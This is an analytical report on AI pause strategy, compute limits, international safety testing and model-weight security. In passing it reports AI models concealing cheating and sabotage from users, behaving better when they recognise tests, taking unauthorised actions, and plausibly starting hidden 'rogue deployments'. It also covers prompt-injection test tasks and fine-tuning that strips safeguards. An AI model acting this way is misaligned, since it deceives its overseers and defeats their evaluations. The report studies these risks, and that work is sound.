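If AI systems could do years of research in a few weeks, a short lead might be enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do it in a decade without AI help. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, would solve it in a few years.

Even this optimistic case requires years, although each AI researcher would do a century of thinking in one year. One reason is that experiments also take time. Suppose each three-week round of research consists of one week of thinking and two weeks of running an experiment. Thinking 100 times as fast cuts the week of thinking to under two hours, but the experiment still takes two weeks. Six months would then allow 12 rounds instead of 8.

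Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot be accelerated and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

With *k* at 100, the speed-up is 1.5 if two-thirds of the work can't be sped up, and 9 if only a tenth can't. AI researchers might also reduce *f*, for instance by choosing better experiments so that they need fewer. The size of *f* in alignment research is unknown.

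AI labour also speeds up capabilities research, probably more than it speeds up safety research. The AI 2040 team's alignment roadmap gives a rough formula in which, if AI multiplies the labour going into AI research in general by some factor, it multiplies safety research labour by that factor to the power of 0.6.

| Labour for AI research in general | Labour for safety research |
|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 1.9 times as much |
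| 15 times as much | 5.1 times as much |

Safety research gains less because much of it is hard to check. Developers can test whether a program runs, and can train a model on millions of such results. But there is no quick way to test an argument about how a future system will behave, and AI systems are good at producing philosophy that looks valid but isn't. However, safety research may depend more on labour and less on computing power than capability research does, so it could make better use of the labour it gets.

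The exponent of 0.6 is a guess. If it is roughly right, AI labour helps safety researchers but also makes their task harder, because the systems they are trying to align improve faster than their own work does. If capability were limited, AI systems could keep working on how to align models at one fixed level, and their labour would add to the available time instead of using it up.

### How much time would a limit on computing power buy?

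The most direct way to slow AI development is to reduce the computing power that companies may use for research. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of questions for further research, gives the team's best estimate of the effect. With a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, would take about six times as long, for example six years instead of one. The team is 80% confident that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8.

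This estimate comes from a mathematical model in which progress depends on the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the software that uses it. A tenfold cut in computing power slows progress tenfold at first. But researchers keep improving the software, so progress partly recovers.

The size of the recovery depends on two quantities. The first, *r*, is the factor by which software research falls after the cut, since researchers have less computing power for experiments and for running AI assistants. The second, β, measures how quickly software improvements become harder to find. The calculation compares a project with the cut to one without it, when each reaches the same level of capability.

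- Let *N* be how many times slower the restricted project is progressing. It has 10 times less computing power but is only *N* times slower, so its software must be 10/*N* times better.
- Better software is harder to improve further, by a factor of (10/*N*)ᵝ. The restricted project's software therefore improves *r* × (10/*N*)ᵝ times more slowly.
- In the long run, capability and software grow at the same rate, so this factor must equal *N*. Rearranging gives *N*¹⁺ᵝ = *r* × 10ᵝ.

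Suppose the cut reduces software research to a quarter of its previous level, so that *r* is 4. If improvements never get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown is 4. If β is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. As β grows, the slowdown approaches 10. These inputs are only examples, but they show how the slowdown can be close to 6.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The answer also depends on how much researchers need large experiments, which the team estimated by polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut has a smaller effect. If it comes two years before AI can automate programming, the middle estimate falls to about 5.

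A milder rule could also provide years of extra time, according to the same family of models. In one run with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the world stopped adding computing power for experiments and training at the start of 2027, and AI automated programming in 2039 instead of 2030.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that there is a good chance that limited computing power won't slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages, which is a reason to expect less from such rules. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes whether computing power would be a bottleneck as hotly debated. In economic terms, the question is whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, millions of AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power by designing cleverer experiments,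 but if they are complements, the researchers would have to wait for computers to test their ideas. Existing measurements are too weak to settle which is true.

The same uncertainty affects how useful AI labour is for alignment. If AI researchers can manage without large experiments, a limit on computing power gains less time, but safety researchers can get more done in each month of it. If they can't, both effects reverse. Because the effects partly cancel out, the total benefit of a limit may be less uncertain than the six-times estimate.

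A limit on computing power may also reduce what is available for safety research. Suppose a company has a tenth of the computing power for six times as long, and safety research keeps the same share of it. Safety researchers would then have 60% as much computing power in total as they would have had without the limit. They would have more time to think, check results and run experiments in sequence, but they couldn't run more large experiments. If the rules also required companies to raise safety's share from 5% to 25%, the total would be three times what it would have been without the limit.

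### What a company could do with a few months

Without an agreement, the leading company might still have a small lead. The AI 2040 team's rough draft of an alignment roadmap covers what a responsible company should do if its competitors are 1 to 12 months behind. This scenario is close to Greenblatt's Plan C.

The company keeps developing more capable models until they could, if aligned, do essentially all AI research and safety research. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy. It waits because more capable models are more useful as safety researchers. Suppose the company has a six-month lead and wants to keep one month in reserve. If it pauses when AI doubles the speed of safety research, it gets ten months' worth of work out of the remaining five. If it waits until AI makes the research five times as fast, it gets 25 months' worth.

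Waiting to pause also means running more dangerous models before researchers understand them. Until the end of the pause, the company relies on monitoring and restricting its AI systems. The roadmap accepts some extra danger at this stage to have more time later, when it expects the danger to be greater. A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier and still have time for a second pause.

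The pause ends with the handoff, when people let AI systems run further AI development and safety work. From then on, the AI systems also make the strategic decisions. The pause needs to leave them some of the lead, because a less careful competitor could otherwise overtake them while they are still working out how to align their successors.

This plan determines which failures matter most. The most important is an AI system secretly building its own goals into the next generation of models, since those models will eventually be in charge. Sabotage of safety research comes second, as it could lead the company to hand over control to systems that only appear to be aligned. The roadmap ranks an AI system's escape from the company lower, because an escaped system would usually have far less computing power than the company's data centres provide.

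Before the handoff, the company has to decide whether its models deserve trust. It can test their behavior, but a scheming model (one that deliberately hides its goals) may behave well during tests. Under the roadmap, researchers therefore create models with problems resembling scheming and test countermeasures on them, hoping the results carry over to real schemers. Once scheming seems unlikely, ordinary tests become more informative, and developers can use them to improve the models step by step.

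A company with a few months gives up a great deal compared with a world that has a decade:

- *Confidence.* The company has to go ahead while the risk is still substantial, because a competitor will go ahead if it doesn't. The roadmap's writers say that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely result even if the company follows their advice.
- *The chance to start again.* In AI 2040, countries halt at roughly the level of top human experts and can extend the halt indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A company with a six-month lead can't afford to discover in the fifth month that its approach was wrong.
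- *Better kinds of AI.* The scenario uses aligned expert-level systems to develop AI that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. The company has to hand over to the kind of system it already has.
- *Alternatives to the handoff.* One is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, which would let human minds work at AI speed. The roadmap's very uncertain guess is that this would take three to five years of enormous effort, even with powerful AI helping.

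The roadmap also considers a responsible leader that stops for good, lets competitors overtake it and gives them the results of its safety research. It doubts that any chief executive would agree to this, or that hurried competitors would use the results properly. It expects real companies to do worse than the plan anyway, by moving too fast and then drifting into a handoff that nobody consciously chose.

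### Which strategy suits which world?

The value of delay also depends on how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI will arrive. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke, whose ten-level scale of difficulty appeared earlier, compare three strategies. In cooperative development, countries regulate AI and help trustworthy developers stay ahead. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and tries to win the AI race. In a global moratorium, all countries stop developing AI above a certain level of capability. The table shows which strategy the three researchers favour.

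| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate difficulty | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5–20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger safeguards, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

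If transformative AI is more than 20 years away, the world already has the time that a moratorium would provide, and ordinary regulation can keep up. If it is close and alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who builds it first, because nobody can control what they build.

Cooperative development can start with partial coordination, while a moratorium needs unified rules. Countries would pursue strategic advantage under fragmented rules, and doing so would probably fragment the rules further. The three researchers consider this strategy the hardest to reverse, since a country that has tried to dominate its rivals will struggle to win their trust. Moving from cooperative development to a moratorium is easier, because governments can tighten existing rules step by step.

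A government would need to know how hard alignment is to choose a strategy from the table, and no government knows this. Critics argue that even a modest chance of very hard alignment favours a moratorium, because misalignment could be so much worse than a delay. The argument for the other strategies is that a moratorium can fail. A careful country might give up its lead, and somebody else might then build a misaligned system that the careful country could otherwise have defended against. A failed attempt to gain time could therefore be worse than no attempt, so the choice depends on how likely an agreement is to hold as well as on how hard alignment is.

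### Is a decade too little?

Some researchers think even AI 2040 allows too little time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long argued that current methods are unlikely to produce aligned superintelligence. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who wrote a MIRI report on possible strategies, prefer "Off Switch and Halt". In this plan, countries would first develop the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and could then agree to a worldwide halt. Barnett and Scher think researchers might need decades to understand AI well enough to continue safely.

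Kokotajlo agrees that a decade of human research would probably not be enough, so the disagreement is mainly about AI labour. AI 2040 relies on AI systems capable enough to solve alignment but safe enough to use. Supporters of a halt tend to think no such systems exist, because any system able to do the hardest parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust with that work. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a review of AI 2040 and the responses to it, objects that millions of exceptionally intelligent AI agents would escape human control under any regulations.

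No experiment has yet settled this dispute, which is about models whose work people could no longer follow. The current evidence comes from models that people can still check on many tasks. If the supporters of a halt are right, the years after AI reaches expert level would add danger instead of useful research, and a decade spent approaching that level would be worth less than Greenblatt's figures suggest.

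The review also points out that AI 2040 needs alignment to be hard enough that the world needs the plan, but easy enough that researchers can finish before the agreement falls apart. The plan therefore targets the middle of the ten-level scale, where time makes the most difference.

### Could delay make things worse?

In 2023, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* set out the case for making progress early and gradually. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The essay's two writers were trying to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning at the time, and were not fully convinced by it themselves.

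They distinguish the time before AI becomes very powerful from the time during its final rise. The later period is more useful because researchers can experiment on the systems that matter and governments can respond to dangers they can see. A pause today might shorten this later period. If chip makers keep improving their products during the pause, developers will have more computing power available when it ends, and progress could then be sudden.

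One reader of the essay suggests in a comment that a six-month pause now might take three months off the later period. In that case, the pause makes sense only if a month now is worth more than half as much as a month in the later period. Another reader guesses that time in the later period is ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both guesses are right, an early pause would do alignment research more harm than good.

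The essay favoured moving early partly because only a handful of companies, all Western, were at the frontier, which made coordination easier. That reason has weakened, because by 2026 any serious plan to slow down has to include China. One reader also objected that developers can't simply choose a slow final rise, since its speed depends largely on the technology. Moving quickly in the early years might therefore use up time without making the later years any slower.

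The claim that extra time is worth more late in AI development has held up better, and supporters of AI 2040 largely share it. In their scenario, AI reaches expert level before the long halt, and the roadmap for a short lead places its pause at the same stage. The strongest conclusion from the 2023 argument is that an agreement should take effect at the right moment and also limit the growth of computing power.

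### Is alignment easy enough that delay buys little?

The same 2023 essay lists reasons for optimism about alignment. Language models learn a lot about human values from their training data, so developers don't have to describe those values from scratch. Checking alignment research may be much easier than doing it, in which case people can safely use AI assistants for the research. And if progress is gradual, each generation of models can help align the next. If all this is true, extra years would help less.

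Sceptics about a pause add that safety research depends on real use, because developers discover problems when millions of people use a product, then fix them and release a better version. A pause would interrupt this process, so researchers might learn little during the pause. One participant in the debate puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4% and doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. This person also worries that enforcing a pause would concentrate power in governments and delay medical advances.

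A pause on capability, however, needn't stop companies from selling and improving the models they already have, so much of what they learn from users could continue. And without a pause, AI systems might go from human level to far beyond it in a few months, leaving people no time to learn from one generation before the next arrived. In that case, safety might get a few months at perhaps 7% of a company's research effort. Adding two years and raising the share to 70% would give researchers roughly ten times as long with ten times the effort. Supporters of such a pause guess that it would cut the risk of AI takeover by a third to a half.

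Supporters of delay can also try to estimate the harm it does. Suppose that each year without advanced AI is as bad as 0.5% of people dying, because people miss out on medicine and wealth, and that a takeover is as bad as 60% of people dying. Then a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of takeover by at least 0.5/60, or about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 30% needs the year to remove only about one thirty-sixth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 4% needs it to remove about a fifth, which is much harder. The calculation ignores future generations, who would also lose from a takeover, and the political downsides of enforcing the delay.

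Much of the disagreement about delay therefore comes from disagreement about the size of the danger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that countries should work hard to be able to restrain AI development, and that even limited or temporary restraint can help significantly. It also accepts that new evidence could show that the available ways of doing so are not worth using on balance.

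Governments could also make a slowdown conditional on how fast AI is improving. One proposal is to guarantee at least two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability, unless researchers have already found a robust method of alignment. If the transition would take that long without intervention, nobody would have to slow down. If it would take five months, progress would have to be six times slower. The AI Futures Project's middle estimate suggests this would require cutting computing power for research to a tenth.

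## What is lost when countries test AI models separately?

More time helps alignment researchers only if they can test whether their methods work. When countries test models separately, each may learn less from its own tests and be unable to compare its results with anyone else's. How serious this is depends partly on what the evaluators can see. Two institutes can put the same questions to the same model and get very different evidence if one can see more of the model than the other.

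An alignment evaluation measures how often a model does what people intend when it could do something else. For example, evaluators might ask an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) to repair a program, but leave a loophole that lets it make a broken program look repaired. They then measure the share of attempts in which the agent uses the loophole.

### What evaluators can see

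| Access | What evaluators can do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Read the model's answers and watch its actions | Plans that the model doesn't act on during the test |
| Reasoning | Read the chain of thought behind each action | Anything the model doesn't put into words |
| Weights | Measure or alter the model's internal activity, and train it further | What taught the model to behave this way |
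| Training record | Check which behaviour the developer rewarded and what went wrong | Effects of training that nobody noticed or understands |

Evaluators can learn a lot from a model's chain of thought. According to Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating strategies out of its summaries for users but described them as cheating in its chain of thought. In 76% of the cases where it continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but didn't disclose it. Evaluators without the chain of thought would have had to infer this from the model's actions.

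### When a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently in tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues list it among the main developments since early 2025 and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release.

A simple calculation shows how it distorts results. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *m* of real situations, recognises a fraction *a* of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Evaluators will then measure a failure rate of

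*m*(1 − *a*).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does recognise. An institute with realistic tests, of which the model recognises 20%, will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. An institute with artificial tests, of which the model recognises 80%, will measure 2% and might approve the model. Neither institute can correct its figure without knowing what share of its tests the model recognises.

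Evaluators can look for *a* in the chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its April 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks). In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, this activity suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested, according to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*. That figure isn't quite the *a* in the formula, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual.

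The system card also describes experiments in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being in a test. Such experiments can show whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, but nobody can repeat them without the weights. Anthropic also searched training transcripts, which outsiders normally do not see, for awareness of graders that the model did not express.

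Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised tests so often that Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, couldn't meaningfully assess its alignment.

OpenAI measures something similar, which it calls "verbalized metagaming". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines this as a model reasoning in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI uses another AI model to search the chain of thought for such passages. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that a more capable model may simply mention its suspicions less. The essay points out that Astra solves more hacking tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol with far less written reasoning, which could mean that more of its reasoning is hidden. It could also mean that Astra is more efficient, and we can't tell which from the chain of thought alone.

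Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. After one round of reinforcement learning, an experimental model's reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested or trained.

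This is why the training record becomes more valuable as models improve. It shows what developers rewarded, and so what a model may have learned to expect from a test. It also shows whether a test resembles the exercises used in training, in which case a good result may not generalize. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI updated it to clarify which evaluations it had built after training, and to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. An outside institute would need the training record to check OpenAI's explanation.

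### The same test in different countries

Governments have tried to make their tests comparable through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which started in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

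For its first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had three institutes test Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose easy, well-known tests to compare their methods.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, correct answers | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

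The gap between the highest and lowest maths scores came from the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, and from limits on how much the model could write. The institutes found this by sharing their code and reading each other's logs. Their corrections reduced the gap from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

The F1 score combines how much of the correct answer a model gives with how much of its answer is correct. Here the Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions, while the other two institutes used basic ones. Nobody made a mistake, but a reader who saw only the scores of 73.3 and 82.7 might think they came from different models.

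Alignment tests are harder to compare because they rarely have an answer key. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and similar harms, and people and an AI judge marked the responses. One model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%.

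The AI judge often missed harmful responses that began with a warning. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of those. A country that relied on the judge would have measured a failure rate of about 10% instead of 20%.

Human annotators also disagreed. One model gave similar advice in English and French on disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought it was detailed enough to help a criminal. Different national laws can also change what a test measures. The Canadian team pointed out that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violations under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Human disagreement was the smaller problem, though, since more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in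 the models' responses.

The third exercise moved on to agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the institutes ran in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, a file contained hidden instructions to steal data, or an innocent request carried a risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets that included a password.

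In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a large closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model in about 23%. One AI judge disagreed with human annotators in about 23% of cases, and another in about 28%. In English alone, annotators noticed at least seven cases where an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation.

The Canadian team found that agents sometimes behaved more safely in Farsi than in English when a harmless request led them to a file with malicious instructions. The team thinks the agents were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. An institute that tested only in Farsi could easily have mistaken incompetence for safety.

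In a separate part of the exercise, British, Australian and EU evaluators gave hacking puzzles to two open-weight models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

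Joint testing doesn't prevent every error. The detailed results show model E performing worse as evaluators increased the randomness of its output, but the report's key findings attribute the decline to model F. UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. Readers can spot the contradiction because the institutes published the detailed results.

The institutes also found that doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), hardly helped these two models. More recently, UK AISI found that raising limits on computing power changes both measured capability and how fast AI appears to progress. A setting that makes no difference for weak models may matter a lot for the next generation, so a shared testing standard will need regular revision.

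None of the three exercises tested for scheming. The United States, where most leading developers are based, took part in the first exercise but isn't listed as a participant in the other two. The exercises are therefore better evidence that separate tests can give different results than that governments can already test alignment together.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment for its Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information, such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion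 from public models alone.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process, writes in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to decide beforehand what argument it wanted to make about risk, and then ask questions whose connection to misalignment was obvious at a glance. It could ask about dangers it already had in mind, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed a danger nobody at METR had thought of. One of Cotra's friends compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

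The companies could also redact what they had shared. For months, until the companies finished redacting, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many new considerations. In METR's first exercise inside a company, the group was one employee, who for three weeks couldn't tell a manager how the work was going.

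Separate national arrangements could create more groups like this. A British and a Japanese evaluator might each know half of what explains a failure but not be allowed to discuss it with each other. When access is voluntary, companies can also refuse to answer questions or decline to take part.

METR carried out a second assessment between August and October. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let METR analyse their internal incidents and check whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Both would give it a closer view of the training record.

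### Should everyone see all the research?

AI 2040 proposes a US–China agreement under which anyone could see almost everything an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customer data would stay private.

Cotra argues that this "total research transparency" would make alignment rules easier to write. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts mattered, and they could discuss what they found with anyone from the start. They would be more likely to agree on which ways of developing AI are dangerous.

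Full transparency would also make the rules easier to enforce. METR now has to ask companies whether they follow a practice, but it could then check for itself. Governments could also write broader rules, because they wouldn't need to foresee every loophole. If a company followed the wording of a rule but violated its purpose, researchers at rival companies would notice and would have the expertise and motive to complain. Cotra adds that openness would make it harder for a company to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies depend on.

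The commercial objection is that companies would lose research worth enormous sums and might invest less in new research if competitors could copy it immediately. Cotra also accepts that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. In the race models described earlier, a smaller lead leaves the leader less room to be careful, so publishing everything without also limiting development could increase the danger. Developers in countries outside the agreement could also use the published methods.

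Full openness wouldn't solve alignment either, since outsiders could know exactly how a company trained its model and still not understand the model's behaviour.

Cotra doubts that governments will go this far and expects a more limited system based on independent audits. METR's experience still supports much of the argument. Evaluators could gain a lot from open-ended questions and wider discussion among themselves, even if the public never saw the answers.

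### Who can test whose models?

UK AISI has access to AI models that ordinary customers don't. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters switched off, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5.

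Most other testers couldn't examine Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5 was publicly available, but their results for it were still hard to compare. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the model refused some test questions for safety reasons. Evaluators could either count a refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In one set of ten tests, the older model handled about 8% of tasks. If half of its answers were correct, the choice of method alone would change the score by about four percentage points.

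American evaluators can see some models before release under the voluntary framework described earlier. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says the center will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network (NIST, 2026). The center's tests can still be good science, but other governments have an understandable reason to check the results.

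The EU can demand access by law, though its evaluation unit is small. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and also works with UK AISI, so some methods and experience can cross borders even where the rules differ.

To test each other's models, China and the West depend heavily on what the other side releases. In 2025, METR published tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which it ran without the developers' involvement. Because these models are open-weight, Western evaluators can examine their internal activity, which they can't do with most leading American models. But they don't have the training records and can't test models that Chinese companies haven't released.

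Chinese evaluators can do the same with Western open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. With closed models, they have at most the access a customer has. They also have no regular way to share code and logs with the network's members. If a Chinese institute measured 90% and an American one measured 96% on the same test, each might suspect the other of bias, even if the difference came from a fault in the software that reads the answers.

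### Why keep some tests separate?

Results from a single worldwide test would be easy to compare, but developers would soon learn what was in it. They could train their models to pass, or do so by accident if the questions ended up in the training data. Developers can't easily prepare a model for questions that a foreign institute keeps secret, but the questions are harder to keep secret when the institute runs the test on the developer's own computers.

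Testing separately also limits the damage from a bad test. Suppose each test misses 30% of misaligned models. If all countries use the same test, 30% of misaligned models will pass everywhere. If three countries use tests that fail independently, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, will pass all three.

Real tests aren't fully independent. Many institutes use the same public question sets, and a model that is good at recognising tests could deceive all of them at once. Extra tests also produce more false alarms. If each of the three tests wrongly fails 10% of aligned models, and their errors are independent, 27% of those models will fail at least one. Institutes then have to compare their methods to find which result is wrong, as they did with the maths scores.

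AI companies already use independent tests in this way. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed, and Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that they found strengths and weaknesses in both companies' models. Anthropic's later system card for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models cites METR's external testing as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. Such agreement is most informative when the outside evaluator designs its own tests and has enough access to find something the developer missed.

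Countries that test AI models separately duplicate work. In the agent exercise, institutes divided the work by language and expertise. They translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools, and native speakers had to check the translations. If ten institutes each did this alone, they would spend much of their time repairing the same faults, and smaller countries might not be able to test agents at all.

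Countries can avoid much of this loss without adopting a common test by sharing software, settings, scoring rules and logs while each keeps some questions secret. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute similarly recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help attackers or end up in training data. Such sharing requires only partial coordination. It would help most between the United States and China, whose evaluators currently share the least with each other.

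## What changes when models are stolen, copied or openly released?

Evaluators test the version of a model that its developer runs. Anyone else who obtains the model can change it after the test, and much of the developer's alignment work may be lost. A thief can steal the weights, a competitor can train its own model on the original's outputs (distillation), or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download.

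| Route | What the new holder gets | What happens to the alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The full model, to run and modify in secret | Comes with the model, but the thief can train it away |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the original's abilities | The copy learns only what its training examples carry |
| Open release | The full model, for everyone, permanently | Comes with the model, but any user can train it away |

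A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and shut the model down. It can't do any of this for a version on someone else's computers, whether that version was stolen, copied or openly released.

When a model is stolen, copied or openly released, the danger for alignment is that its new holder may retrain it without knowing how this affects its honesty or goals, and then run it with nobody watching. Losing its safeguards doesn't necessarily make a model misaligned. If it no longer refuses to help with weapons but does exactly what its new holder wants, the problem is misuse.

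### How well do developers protect their weights?

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and defined five security levels, each of which includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, more than one proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
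| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because companies must keep their models online for customers. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The levels therefore rest on expert judgement, as does the ten-level scale of alignment difficulty.

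Laboratories' statements suggest that none had reached the top security levels by 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, says Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer's protections do. Anthropic's protections are roughly at SL3, two levels below what RAND thinks a company would need against a state's most determined efforts.

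Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once AI can do the work of top research teams. The company won't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains Anthropic's argument that it might fall behind if other companies didn't match some of its commitments, and that this would be bad for safety. Security is therefore part of the alignment tax, and competition discourages companies from accepting it.

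Security improvements may also come too late. Anthropic aims to complete a broad security upgrade by July 2027, but thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It also doubts that isolated networks, which RAND requires for SL5, will be feasible within one or two years.

OpenAI has already delayed some development to improve security. According to the company, it held back certain large training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for the training environment, and restarted a major one on 28 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new rules included stronger protection of model weights and restricted network access. OpenAI acted partly because it couldn't rule out that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human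 help. Someone who stole a model with that ability could use it to steal other models.

RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model's weights had leaked at least once, and perhaps twice, with no way to get them back. The experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a software flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to several models. One of these models, Mythos Preview, remained reachable for about two weeks. The contractors didn't get the weights, but a competitor can distil a model using only its answers.

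### Do safeguards survive further training?

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make such safeguards permanent. Further training consistently undid the safeguards within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.) This is probably because late training hides a model's abilities without removing them, so a little more training brings them back.

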